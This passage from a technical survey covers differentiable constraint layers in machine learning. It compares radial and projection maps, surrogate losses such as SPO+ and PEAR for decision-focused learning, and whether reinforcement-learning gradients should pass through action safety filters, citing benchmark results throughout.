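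L · (1 − r(M²)) · D

With L = D = 1 and the settings above, the bound is about 0.0094 for M = 10. Raising M to 100 divides the bound by about 100 but also divides the derivative at the limit by about 1,000. A policy that has moved far out to get close to the boundary will therefore return slowly if the best decision later moves into the interior.

Schneider and Kuhn tested this case on 1,024 quadratic programs whose solutions lie on one face of a polytope. As a control, they used a hard radial projection and pulled its output toward the anchor by the fixed factor r(M²). The control has the same limiting margin from the boundary as the soft map, but it sends all outside points on the same ray to a single point. The two maps had almost equal regret up to M = 2. At M = 16, the control's relative regret was 0.055 and the soft map's was 0.065, with standard deviations of about 0.005. Without a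 limit on u, RAYEN, an existing hard radial layer, also had lower regret than the soft map (0.053 against 0.064).

Mapping many proposals to the same output may even have helped here. With the hard map, the network only has to find the right direction, because any point outside the feasible set in that direction gives the same output. With the soft map, the network also has to keep increasing the length of u.

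### Benchmarks

The main comparisons average results over five random seeds. In the portfolio tasks, a network divides money among investments with a cap on each share, and the score is the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation. In the ride-sharing task, it distributes cars over 150 city zones, and the score is the fraction of demand served. The other two tasks are quadratic programs, one for routing flow through an eight-node network and one for running power plants on a grid with 118 nodes. Both are scored by the relative gap to the best possible objective value.

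| Task | Better if | Closest-point projection | RAYEN | Soft-Radial Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, 11 funds | higher | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Portfolio, 50 stocks | higher | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Ride-sharing | higher | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Network flow | lower | 0.10 | 1.51 | 1.52 |
| Power plants | lower | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The comparison with RAYEN is the best test of the one-to-one property, because both methods move points along rays from an interior point, but only RAYEN maps different outside points to the same point. Soft-Radial Projection was clearly ahead only on the 11 funds. Part of that lead may come from its two extra tuning settings, k and the form of r. It may also come from the method's pull toward its anchor, here an equal split, which can be hard to beat when returns are noisy. The method's low turnover (0.04, against 0.11 for RAYEN) suggests that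 its portfolios changed little.

RAYEN's success on the first three tasks suggests that the number of gradient directions lost matters more than whether any are lost. Outside the feasible set, a hard radial map removes only the gradient component along the ray, while a closest-point projection can remove many directions when each of 150 zones has a cap.

On the network-flow task, the projection performed best by a wide margin. A likely reason is that the minimum-cost flow has many edges at their limits, which puts it on a low-dimensional face of the feasible set. A projection returns points on such faces for a whole region of proposals. If components are limited to 1 and the best decision is the corner (1, 1), the projection maps the proposal (4, 5) to that corner. A hard radial map centered at 0 returns (0.8, 1), and it reaches the corner only if the two components are equal. The normal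 cone at the corner makes the corner easy for the projection to reach, but it also blocks the gradient when the corner is the wrong decision.

Radial maps are much faster than projection when the feasible set is fixed. Finding where a ray leaves a polytope requires computing only one ratio per constraint. In the 11-fund task, a forward pass took 0.76 milliseconds with Soft-Radial Projection and 5.81 milliseconds with closest-point projection. On the power grid, training took 3.7 seconds with the soft map and more than two hours with the projection. Schneider and Kuhn computed that projection with Dykstra's algorithm, an iterative method, and a faster solver would narrow the gap.

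Because the soft map alters feasible points, a trained network needs further training after the map is attached. In another set of quadratic programs, attaching the map without further training gave a relative gap of 0.24, compared with 0.18 for RAYEN. Further training with the layer in place reduced the gaps to 0.029 for the soft map and 0.036 for RAYEN.

### Three control tasks with gradients through a simulator

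Walter and colleagues compared the ray mask with projection using the short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC) learning algorithm. SHAC backpropagates rewards through a differentiable simulation for a limited number of steps and uses a learned critic to estimate the rewards after that. The gradient passes through the safety filter at every step, so the filter's Jacobian affects training. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, and running a household's battery and heat pump. The researchers ran each combination of task and filter with ten random seeds, using settings tuned for training without a filter.

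| Task | No filter | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Quadrotor | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| Energy system | −114,164 | −89,167 | −8,793 |

These average returns leave out runs that never converged. Two of the ten pendulum runs failed to converge under plain projection, compared with one of ten without any filter and none with the ray mask. Walter and colleagues attribute the extra failures under projection to the pendulum's one-dimensional action, because an active constraint then removes the entire gradient. These differences are small, so the counts alone are weak evidence.

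On the quadrotor task, the ray mask also had a better average return than projection. The best action in a balancing task is usually safe, so a policy that proposes an unsafe action needs the inward part of the gradient. However, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (−307 to −197 for the mask and −394 to −265 for projection), and both filters did much worse than training without one. The mask also took longer to converge, at about 67,000 simulation steps, compared with 46,000 for projection and 20,000 without a filter.

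In the energy task, the ray mask's advantage was about tenfold, but stronger gradients may not be the reason. Random disturbances make this task's gradients unreliable, and Walter and colleagues suggest that weaker gradients stabilized learning. The ray mask's results also varied widely between two algorithms that do not differentiate through the simulator. It gave the best energy return with soft actor-critic (−1,843, against −150,179 for projection) but by far the worst with PPO (−339,006, against −2,293).

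### Modified filters

Walter and colleagues also tried three changes. Regularization adds the penalty on the distance between the proposed and the safe action. Passthrough keeps the ray mask in the forward pass but uses the identity as its Jacobian. The hyperbolic ray mask replaces the linear scaling with

R = d_safe · tanh(t/d_safe)/tanh(d_all/d_safe)

where t and R are again the distances of the proposal and the output from the center. For actions between −3 and 3 with a safe range from −1 to 1, it maps 0.5 to 0.46 instead of 0.17, so it alters safe actions much less. But its derivative at a proposal of 2 is only 0.07 instead of 0.33. A one-to-one map from the larger interval onto the smaller one has an average derivative of exactly ⅓, so a derivative near 1 inside the safe range leaves little for proposals outside it.

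The table shows how many of ten runs got stuck.

| Filter | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Energy system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection, regularized | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ray mask | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ray mask, regularized | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ray mask, passthrough | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hyperbolic ray mask | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic ray mask, regularized | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With regularization, projection matched training without a filter. This is the study's hardest result to reconcile with the one-to-one view, because projection still mapped different proposals to the same output, yet a simple penalty made up for most of the damage. One run still got stuck, possibly because the penalty was too weak, since the filter intervened more often in the runs that failed to converge. For the ray mask, regularization sped up learning on the quadrotor, but it remained slower than training without a filter.

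Passthrough closed the quadrotor gap, but five of its 30 runs got stuck. It can also lead training toward the wrong action when the unconstrained optimum is unsafe. Suppose both components of the action must stay between −1 and 1, the center of the safe set is (0, 0), and the unconstrained optimum is (3, 0.5). The best safe action is (1, 0.5), but passthrough training moves toward about (1, 0.17), where the line from the center to the optimum crosses the boundary.

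The plain hyperbolic mask produced worse policies than projection on the balancing tasks, even though its Jacobian has full rank. Walter and colleagues suspect that its small gradients outside the safe set are the cause. With regularization, the mask had the best quadrotor result of all the filters, though regularized projection did about as well.

### Finding a center for every state

All these maps need a point inside the safe set, and in control problems the safe set changes with the state. Tabas and Zhang take the point from a simple linear controller already known to be safe, which works if the state is in the interior of the region that the controller can keep safe. Their later paper, *Safe and Efficient Model Predictive Control Using Neural Networks* (2022), gets the point from a preliminary "Phase I" problem. Equality constraints leave no interior, so Schneider and Kuhn first restrict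 the problem to the directions that satisfy them. The safe set must also be convex, or at least contain the whole line segment from the chosen interior point to each of its other points, so it cannot be in two separate pieces.

A poor center can hurt training. Walter and colleagues compared two ways of finding the center. Their standard method fits a simple symmetric shape inside the safe set and uses its middle. The other method, which needs less computation, projects the unsafe proposal onto the boundary, continues in a straight line to the opposite side of the set, and takes the midpoint. It leaves safe actions unaltered, so the map is not one-to-one. With this second method, the return fell from −251 to −432 on the quadrotor task and from −8,793 to −79,594 on the energy task. They conclude that a smooth map matters more than intervening rarely. The result favors a one-to-one map, although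 the two methods also place the center differently.

Radial maps are faster than projection on fixed sets, but slower when they must first search for a center. In 10,000 steps of pendulum training with SHAC, projection took 5.1 times as long as training without a filter, and the ray mask took 9.9 times as long. The ray mask solves a conic program to fit the shape and a linear program to find the boundary along the ray, while projection solves only one quadratic program. If the designer specifies the safe set directly, its center is already known and the ray mask needs only the linear program. These timings come from general-purpose software, and Walter and colleagues expect a custom implementation to be faster.

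## Does smoothing remove the zero gradients?

Adding a quadratic term to a linear program makes its solution a continuous function of the predicted costs. For training, the loss also has to change when a bad prediction changes slightly. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization*, by Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, argues that regret still does not change over much of the range of predicted costs. They keep the smoothed layer but train on a loss other than regret.

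### Regret after smoothing

In the two-item problem with true costs of 1 and 2, the whole unit should go to the first item. The predicted costs are ĉ₁ and ĉ₂, and the predicted gap is d = ĉ₂ − ĉ₁, whose true value is 1. With γ = 0.5, the smoothed layer gives the first item a share of ½ + d, clipped to [0, 1], and the regret is 1 minus that share.

| Predicted gap d | Share of the first item | Regret | Slope of the regret |
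|---|---|---|---|
| below −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | ½ + d | ½ − d | −1 |
| above 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the network predicts costs of 1.9 and 1.1, the gap d is −0.8. The whole unit goes to the wrong item and the regret is 1, its largest possible value, but the gradient of the regret is zero. Without smoothing, the regret would jump from 1 to 0 at d = 0. The quadratic term turns this jump into a ramp but leaves the regret flat on both sides of it. A log barrier would give those flat parts a small slope.

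The quadratic term adds curvature to the objective, but the solution is still at the corner (0, 1), where the active constraints make the entire gradient zero.

Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues tested smoothing on problems in which a solver picks the most valuable of up to 100 items. The predicted values were whole numbers in random order, so the top item always led by 1. The gradient of the regret was zero whenever the smoothing weight was below 1. Larger weights restored the gradient but changed the solution. With a weight of 2, the solver picks three quarters of the top item and one quarter of the runner-up.

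### A loss that keeps its slope

A surrogate loss replaces regret with a function that has more informative gradients. The best-known one for linear objectives is SPO+, which Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, derived as an upper bound on regret. Write x(c) for the best decision under costs c. The regret is c·x(ĉ) − c·x(c), and adding and subtracting 2ĉ·x(ĉ) gives

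(c − 2ĉ)·x(ĉ) + 2ĉ·x(ĉ) − c·x(c)

The first term can only grow if we replace x(ĉ) with the feasible decision that maximizes it. The second can only grow if we replace x(ĉ) with x(c), because no feasible decision is cheaper than x(ĉ) under the predicted costs. The result is

SPO+ = max over feasible x of (c − 2ĉ)·x + 2ĉ·x(c) − c·x(c)

This function is convex in ĉ because it is a maximum of linear functions plus a linear term. Elmachtoub and Grigas compare it to the hinge loss of support vector machines, a convex upper bound on the number of classification errors. A subgradient (a slope that remains valid at kinks) is 2(x(c) − x(2ĉ − c)). Computing it requires running the solver once with costs 2ĉ − c, without differentiating the solver.

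In the example, SPO+ equals max(0, 1 − 2d), which is 2.6 at d = −0.8. The costs 2ĉ − c are (2.8, 0.2), so the solver picks the second item and the gradient is (2, −2). Steps of size 0.1 move the gap from −0.8 to −0.4, 0, 0.4 and then 0.8. At 0.8, both the regret and SPO+ are zero. SPO+ becomes flat only once the predicted gap is at least half the true gap, so training leaves a margin for error.

We can also compute SPO+ with the smoothed layer by replacing x(2ĉ − c) with the smoothed solution. This adds a term to the gradient that contains the layer's Jacobian. At d = −0.8 the Jacobian is zero, but the two decisions differ, so the gradient is still (2, −2).

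Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues also use a contrastive loss proposed by Mulamba and colleagues:

(ĉ − c)·(x(c) − x(ĉ))

With an ordinary solver, the gradient of this loss is x(c) − x(ĉ). It becomes zero as soon as the right item has the lower predicted cost, so training can stop with a gap barely above zero. Smoothing helps here, because with the smoothed solution in place of x(ĉ), the loss keeps falling until d = 0.5. The smoothed loss is not convex in this example, since its slope steepens from −1 to −2.5 as d rises past −0.5, although the paper states that smoothing makes it convex. Still, the loss is never flat where the smoothed regret is positive.

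### Regret against surrogates on benchmarks

Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues compared these losses on shortest paths through a grid, knapsack problems and facility location, which involves choosing which sites to open and which customers each one serves. They used linear predictors, although the true costs were nonlinear. The table gives the average relative regret on test data over five runs. The three middle columns use a quadratically smoothed layer in cvxpylayers, and the last uses SPO+ with an ordinary linear-program solver.

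| Task | Prediction error | Regret, smoothed | SPO+, smoothed | Contrastive, smoothed | SPO+, ordinary solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path, 5×5 grid | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Path, 10×10 grid | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Knapsack, 100 items | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Knapsack, 200 items | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Facilities, 50 customers | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
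| Facilities, 100 customers | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Both surrogates beat smoothed regret on every task. On the knapsack and facility problems, smoothed regret did worse than training only on prediction error. SPO+ gave almost the same results with and without the smoothed layer, so its advantage comes from the loss, not from differentiating through the solver.

Cvxpylayers is slow, so the paper also tests DYS-Net, a layer that approximates the smoothed solution with a fixed number of simple iterations. Its backward pass replaces the Jacobian of the iteration with the identity matrix. On the facility problem with 250 customers, the contrastive loss with DYS-Net had a regret of 0.10 and took 4.2 seconds per epoch, compared with 0.15 and 28.8 seconds for SPO+ with an exact integer solver. On the largest grid, SPO+ had slightly lower regret (0.46 against 0.47) but took about four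 times as long.

Training directly on regret also worked better with DYS-Net in most cases. On the facility problem with 50 customers, regret fell from 0.22 to 0.09, matching SPO+. This is probably because DYS-Net does not compute the exact Jacobian, so it does not reproduce all of the Jacobian's zeros. With 250 customers, however, direct training still had a regret of 0.25, worse than the 0.17 from training on prediction error.

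### When a surrogate prefers the wrong decision

A surrogate loss can have a useful slope and still lead to the wrong decision. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, under conditions they call mild, minimizing SPO+ also minimizes regret. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) bounds the excess regret possible for a given excess SPO+ loss. The bounds hold for feasible sets with flat sides and are much stronger for certain smoothly curved ones.

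A lopsided distribution of costs can break this link. Suppose the true gap is 1 in 70% of samples and −3 in the rest, and the features do not tell the network which is which. Always choosing the first item gives an average regret of 0.9, and always choosing the second gives 0.7. The average SPO+ loss is

0.7 · max(0, 1 − 2d) + 0.3 · max(0, 2d + 3)

Its minimum is at d = 0.5, which selects the first item. A model trained on squared error would predict the average gap, −0.2, and select the second. Smoothed regret also has its minimum on the correct side, but gradient descent may never reach it from a flat region.

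Other surrogates are designed to approximate the true regret more closely. According to *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates* (2025), a loss that Huang and Gupta built from directional gradients outperforms earlier approaches when the prediction model is badly misspecified. Some methods learn the surrogate, such as LANCER, which trains a neural network to approximate the decision loss and keeps adjusting it as the predictor changes.

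### Regret gradients from the active set

PEAR (Projected Error As Regret-gradient) keeps regret as the loss. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, by Lee, Jin and Lee, considers objectives of the form ½xᵀQx + c·x and assumes positive definite Q, LICQ and strict complementarity. Let A again hold the gradients of the active constraints. The paper proves that

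gradient of the regret = P(ĉ − c), with P = Q⁻¹ − Q⁻¹Aᵀ(AQ⁻¹Aᵀ)⁻¹AQ⁻¹

The proof starts from the gradient of the true objective at the chosen decision x, which is Qx + c. The KKT conditions for the predicted costs give Qx + ĉ + Aᵀμ = 0, so Qx + c = −(ĉ − c) − Aᵀμ. Multiplying this by the Jacobian of the solution, −P, gives P(ĉ − c), because P maps every combination of active constraint normals, including Aᵀμ, to zero. The regret gradient is therefore the prediction error, scaled by the curvature, without the part that cannot affect the decision. Computing it requires the active set and the solution of one linear system with a row per active constraint. Like SPO+, it also requires the true costs in the training data.

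For linear programs, PEAR adds the usual quadratic term, so Q is γ times the identity. PEAR includes this term in its regret, whereas Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues score the smoothed decision by its linear cost alone. Suppose the true gap in the two-item problem is 0.2 and γ is 0.5. Training on the linear cost pushes the predicted gap d up to 0.5, where the first item gets everything. PEAR's gradient on the ramp is proportional to d − 0.2, so training stops when d reaches the true gap of 0.2.

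Off the ramp, PEAR has the same problem as before. At d = −0.8 the active constraints leave no free direction, so P is zero. Lee, Jin and Lee acknowledge that the gradient can stay weak after smoothing, and for linear programs they add back a little of the removed error n:

g + β(‖g‖/‖n‖)n

Here g is the projected gradient and β is 0.1 by default. The factor ‖g‖ keeps the correction small relative to the gradient, but it also makes the correction zero when g is zero. The correction can therefore strengthen a weak gradient, but it cannot change the prediction of −0.8.

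### How PEAR compares with SPO+

PEAR nevertheless did well on linear benchmarks. Lee, Jin and Lee generated costs as polynomials of the features and trained linear predictors. At degree 8, the hardest setting, PEAR's relative regret on shortest paths was 4.2%, compared with 4.4% for SPO+ and 15.4% for training on prediction error. The gap between PEAR and SPO+ was much smaller than the spread across five runs. PEAR trained in 38 seconds and SPO+ in 43.

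PEAR's lead was larger on a knapsack problem with 100 items, where its regret was 0.44% and SPO+'s was 0.76%. Part of that lead reflects the time limit, since SPO+ reached its 600-second limit in every knapsack setting. The added normal component accounts for little of the lead, because PEAR still had a regret of 0.48% without it.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that smoothed regret is ineffective. In the earlier benchmarks, it performed worse than prediction error on knapsack problems, but here it performed much better. The two papers use different versions of the regret and different data. The earlier benchmarks added heavy noise to the costs, while these had none. PEAR still outperformed SPO+ when Lee, Jin and Lee added noise of the same size, but by a smaller margin (1.58% against 1.77%). No experiment has trained models with both versions of the regret on the same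 data, so it is unclear how much the quadratic term in PEAR's loss matters.

PEAR also performed better than SPO+ when the constraints changed after training. With a new start, destination and direction of travel on the same grid, regret at degree 8 rose to 21% for PEAR and 43% for SPO+. Training on prediction error gave the lowest regret, 14%. A loss that stops changing a prediction once it is correct should transfer better, and PEAR's predictions were more accurate than SPO+'s on the original shortest-path task. On the knapsack problem, PEAR's predictions were less accurate at all but the lowest degree, yet it still handled changes in capacity better, so accuracy cannot fully explain the difference.

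### Flat for one sample, curved on average

Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026) show in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* that the regret of a linear program, averaged over the data, is locally quadratic in the prediction error. This helps explain why smoothed regret can work.

In the two-item problem, suppose the true gap varies between samples with density p near zero, and every prediction of it is too high by a small amount ε. An exact solver then picks the wrong item only if the true gap lies between −ε and 0. This happens in a share pε of the samples, and the average regret in those samples is ε/2, so the average regret over all samples is pε²/2. Its slope with respect to ε is pε, although the slope is zero for almost every sample. Averaging the samples' gradients does not recover this slope because each sample's regret changes only at a jump, where the solver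 switches items.

Smoothing restores the average slope to pε for any small γ, because PEAR's loss has slope ε/(2γ) on the ramp and the share of samples there is 2γp. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues prove that the curvature from quadratic smoothing approaches the true curvature as the smoothing weight goes to zero. They also note that for linear programs this smoothing coincides with PEAR's projection. In simulations on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube, regret grew as the error raised to a power between 1.98 and 2.02, close to the predicted 2.

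The signal may come from very few samples, such as one in 40 when p = 0.25 and γ = 0.05. The theorem is also limited to small errors around the best possible prediction. If an untrained network predicts a gap of −0.8 for every sample, none is on the ramp and the average gradient is zero too. The flat-regret argument is therefore strongest at the start of training, and training on prediction error first should weaken it.

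### The cost of repeated solves

SPO+ needs a new solve for every training sample in every epoch, and a smoothed layer must also differentiate each solution. Reusing old solutions can save time. When Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues let SPO+ call the solver only 5% of the time, the time per epoch on the largest facility problem fell from 28.8 to 4.3 seconds, but regret rose from 0.15 to 0.19.

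Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson (2025), in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning*, reuse multipliers instead of solutions. Their dual-guided loss is for problems that require exactly one choice from each group of options and have limits shared across groups, such as assigning workers to jobs with limited places. The multiplier on a job's limit represents the value of one more place in that job. The method subtracts these multipliers from the predicted values of each worker's options and applies a softmax, which turns the adjusted values into shares that sum to 1. The loss is the negative of the true value of these shares. Training needs the solver only to update the multipliers, so with an update every 20 epochs it makes one twentieth as many solver calls as SPO+.

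The softmax also smooths the problem, but its gradient can be tiny. The two-item problem has one group and no shared limits, so the method reduces to a softmax over the two costs. At d = −0.8, the slope of the loss is about −0.003 with a temperature of 0.1 and −0.21 with a temperature of 1. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues prove that regret vanishes as the loss approaches its minimum and the temperature falls to zero, but they don't prove that gradient descent reaches the minimum. They found the basic loss hard to minimize when capacity was tight. In practice, they also subtract the prices from the true values in the loss and optionally add a term for prediction error. This term has a slope even where the softmax is nearly flat.

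On matching and knapsack tasks, the dual-guided loss reached low regret much sooner than SPO+ or a quadratically smoothed layer. On the larger instances, the smoothed layer trained on regret finished with the lowest regret, but its lead was modest and took about 100 times as long to reach. Every method in that comparison started from a network trained on prediction error, which would put more samples on the ramp, where gradients are nonzero. This supports the view that a good starting point reduces the zero-gradient problem, although the main comparison used a single starting network and included no run without this pretraining.

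### What stronger smoothing gives up

In the worked example, any γ between 0.8 and 1 would avoid the stall. The prediction of −0.8 would then have a nonzero gradient, and a correct prediction would still give the first item the whole unit. But the same γ must be used for every sample. With γ = 0.9, if another sample has a true gap of 0.2, a correct prediction gives the first item only 61% of the unit. Enough smoothing to correct large errors therefore also splits the unit between items of similar cost, even when the prediction is correct.

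The blurred split itself does no harm after training, because these methods then use the exact solver. But smoothing means that training no longer concentrates on errors that change the decision. Once γ exceeds the size of every predicted gap, PEAR's gradient in the two-item problem is proportional to the error in the gap, as it would be with a squared-error loss on the gap. In Lee, Jin and Lee's experiments, regret on the hardest shortest-path task was 9.4% with a smoothing weight of 0.01, 4.2% with 0.1 and 6.9% with 1. On the knapsack problem, a weight of 0.5 worked best, so the weight needs tuning for each task.

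All of the evidence for surrogates here comes from problems with linear objectives, including discrete ones. In the knapsack tests, SPO+ had the same regret when trained with an integer solver as with the relaxed problem, which allows fractional decisions. The guarantee for the dual-guided loss, however, assumes that the relaxed problem always has a whole-number solution, as shortest-path problems do.

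PEAR also covers quadratic objectives, which need no added smoothing. On a portfolio task its regret was 85.4%, compared with 87.4% for cvxpylayers and 87.9% for qpth, but the standard deviations were about 7 points. In exact arithmetic all three compute the same gradient, so PEAR is no better at moving a quadratic program's solution away from the wrong corner. Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues leave surrogate losses for nonlinear objectives to future work. The local smoothing and distance penalty of Veviurko and colleagues address such problems more directly.

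## Should gradients pass through a safety filter?

A safety filter sits between a policy and the system it controls, so designers can treat it either as the last layer of the policy or as part of the environment. The choice matters only during training, because a trained policy's proposals go through the same filter either way. It determines whether gradients pass through the filter or the policy has to learn the filter's effect from experience.

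In both designs, a critic estimates long-run reward and its slope guides the policy. If the filter belongs to the policy, the critic Q scores the safe action ũ, and the policy's gradient contains the filter's Jacobian J:

∇Q(ũ) · J · ∂u/∂θ

If the filter belongs to the environment, the critic scores the proposal u instead, and no Jacobian appears:

∇Q_env(u) · ∂u/∂θ

Markgraf and colleagues call the two designs "safe policy" and "safe environment" reinforcement learning.

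### The first projected policies

*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) placed a projection after the policy network of a six-joint industrial robot arm. The arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, under 36 joint constraints and 20 collision constraints. The layer was fully differentiable, but the paper left end-to-end training to future work. Its updates used only the recorded proposals, corrected actions and rewards.

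They compared three ways of learning from this record in simulation. Learning from the proposals, as if the filter were part of the environment, took 4,950 episodes to reach an average reward of 700. Learning only from the corrected actions never reached 700, probably because those actions were too unlike the ones the policy would have sampled. Learning from both, with a penalty on proposals that violated constraints, took 3,250 episodes. An unfiltered policy took 5,350 episodes and never properly learned to avoid collisions. Later papers use the name OptLayer for the in-policy design, but these experiments did not test that design.

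*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) examined when a projected policy can still be optimal. Projecting a policy that was trained without the filter can give a poor result. Suppose the goal is to minimize (a₁ − 2)² + (a₁ − a₂)² with a₁ ≤ 1. Without the limit, the best action is (2, 2), which the filter turns into (1, 2), where the objective is 2. The best safe action is (1, 1), where the objective is 1. For methods that choose the action with the best critic score, the paper recommends searching the safe set directly instead of projecting afterward. For deterministic policies whose critic scores safe actions, it shows that leaving out the filter's Jacobian, J, generally biases the gradient.

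Random policies pose a different problem. A projection sends whole regions of proposals to single boundary points, so the safe actions have no ordinary probability density, and the usual gradient formula needs the logarithm of one. The paper gets around this by replacing the projection with a log-barrier version, which keeps nearby proposals distinct. The density of its output is the proposal's density times a determinant. The determinant does not depend on the policy's weights, so it drops out of the derivative of the logarithm. As the barrier parameter goes to zero, the gradient becomes

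E[∇log π(u | x) · A(x, ũ)]

where π is the density of the proposals and the advantage A is how much better the safe action is than the policy's average in state x. An in-environment filter leads to the same formula, since a proposal's advantage there is the advantage of the safe action it becomes.

### The Frank-Wolfe alternative

Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, identified the zero-gradient problem in reinforcement learning with action constraints. They trained a policy to distribute 150 bikes among five stations, using a projection inside the policy to map each proposed action to a safe one, and recorded the gradient on both sides of the projection. The gradient with respect to the safe action was never zero, but the gradient with respect to the proposed action was close to zero for most of training, and the policy made almost no progress.

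Their own method avoids J by giving the policy a target action. It projects the proposal to get ũ, finds the feasible action c that maximizes c · ∇Q(ũ), and moves a small fraction α of the way toward it:

target = ũ + α(c − ũ)

The policy then takes a gradient step to reduce the squared distance between its proposal and the target. This procedure applies the Frank-Wolfe method, an old technique for constrained optimization, to one state at a time.

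Suppose both components must stay between −1 and 1, the policy proposes (2, 0.5), and the best action is (0, 0). The filter returns (1, 0.5). With a value of −½ times the squared distance from the best action, the critic's gradient there is (−1, −0.5), so c = (−1, −1). With α = 0.05 the target is (0.9, 0.425), and the policy moves inward, where an exact Jacobian would have blocked it. The gradient of the squared distance has two parts:

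2(u − ũ) − 2α(c − ũ)

The term 2(u − ũ) is the gradient of the distance penalty from the work on substitute derivatives. The method therefore combines that penalty with a step that improves the safe action, and the penalty accounts for most of the update in this example.

In a network-routing task, the Frank-Wolfe method had an average return of 13,771, compared with 1,668 for the in-policy projection. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with six motors, the returns were 6,513 and 1,399. Lin and colleagues also tested policies that ignored J, but those baselines mixed the two designs. The critic networks in these baselines learned from safe actions, while the policy updates mostly used the critics' slopes at unsafe proposals, where they had no training data.

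### A stronger baseline

In *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) removed this mismatch by training the critic on the proposals. They compared 13 algorithms with ten random seeds each. On HalfCheetah with the power limit from the Frank-Wolfe experiments, this in-environment baseline had an average reward of 8,255, compared with 6,062 for the mismatched version and 6,213 for the Frank-Wolfe method. All three used TD3, an algorithm for deterministic policies. Much of the Frank-Wolfe method's earlier lead may therefore have come from weak baselines, although the underlying algorithm had also changed.

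The benchmark results were less clear for in-policy filters. On a two-joint arm with a circular torque limit, the in-environment filter with a penalty scored 19.7 and the in-policy filter 19.1. On larger robots, differentiating through the filter was too slow at the tuned batch sizes, so Kasaura and colleagues repeated some comparisons with batches of only 16. The table gives the average rewards.

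| Robot | In environment | In environment, penalty | In policy | In policy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,826 | 6,787 | 7,053 | 7,306 |
| Hopper | 3,193 | 3,247 | 3,154 | 3,290 |
| Walker2d | 3,409 | 3,767 | 2,837 | 3,292 |

The in-policy filter did better than the in-environment filter on HalfCheetah and worse on Walker2d, while the differences on Hopper were small. Small batches also hurt the performance of the in-environment filter, which takes less compute. With its tuned batch size, the in-environment filter with a penalty scored 8,475 on HalfCheetah, more than either in-policy version scored with small batches.

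### The case for the environment

If the filter is part of the environment, the learner faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which every action is safe. Any algorithm can run unchanged, and the filter does not have to be differentiable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete argument for this design.

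The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which leaves an action alone if the system can still be kept safe forever afterward and replaces every other action with a safe one. Training is then always safe. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered problem. If the learned policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together achieve a return within ε of the best safe policy's. Keeping the filter out of the gradient therefore doesn't sacrifice performance, provided that training finds a near-optimal policy.

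That condition matters because a gradient method can stall in a flat region that contains no good policy. Real filters are also imperfect. Projection filters commonly use convex inner approximations of the safe set, which block some safe actions, and the best policy may need one of them.

In experiments with a simulated car, Oh and colleagues used a filter that checks whether the car could still stop safely after the proposed action. It allowed no violations in five training runs on either of two tasks, and final returns matched or exceeded those of an unfiltered policy. The filter also sped up training on one task, driving fast around a circle inside a walled area, probably because it prevented unproductive crashes.

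This filter replaces an unsafe proposal with a fallback action that depends only on the state, rather than projecting the proposal, so its Jacobian is zero for every unsafe proposal. Passing gradients through it would therefore be pointless, which makes the in-environment design the natural choice. The experiments did not include an in-policy filter, so they cannot settle whether gradients should pass through a projection.

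### The case for the policy

When the filter is part of the environment, the critic has to learn the filter's effect from data, even though the designer already knows it. For example, if a robot may use a setting of up to 1 in open space but only 0.2 near a wall, the critic must learn the limit in every state and how the filter changes proposals that exceed it. If the filter is instead part of the policy, the policy computes both exactly, and the critic has to be accurate only for safe actions, which are the ones the system carries out.

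The Jacobian also captures how a constraint links different parts of an action. For the two motors sharing a power budget, raising one setting lowers the other. The in-policy gradient includes this trade-off from the start, while an in-environment critic has to learn it from enough varied proposals. For algorithms that backpropagate through a simulator, as in the ray-mask experiments, a differentiable filter is part of the method.

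However, these advantages concern only the directions that survive the projection.

### A flat critic or a rank-deficient Jacobian

Both designs suffer from action aliasing, in which the filter maps many unsafe proposals to the same safe action. In the earlier example with the limit a₁ ≤ 1 and the best action (0, 0.5), an in-policy filter reduced the gradient at the proposal (2, 0.9) to (0, −0.4).

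With the filter in the environment, a perfect critic assigns every proposal with u₁ > 1 the value

Q_env(u) = −½(1 + (u₂ − 0.5)²)

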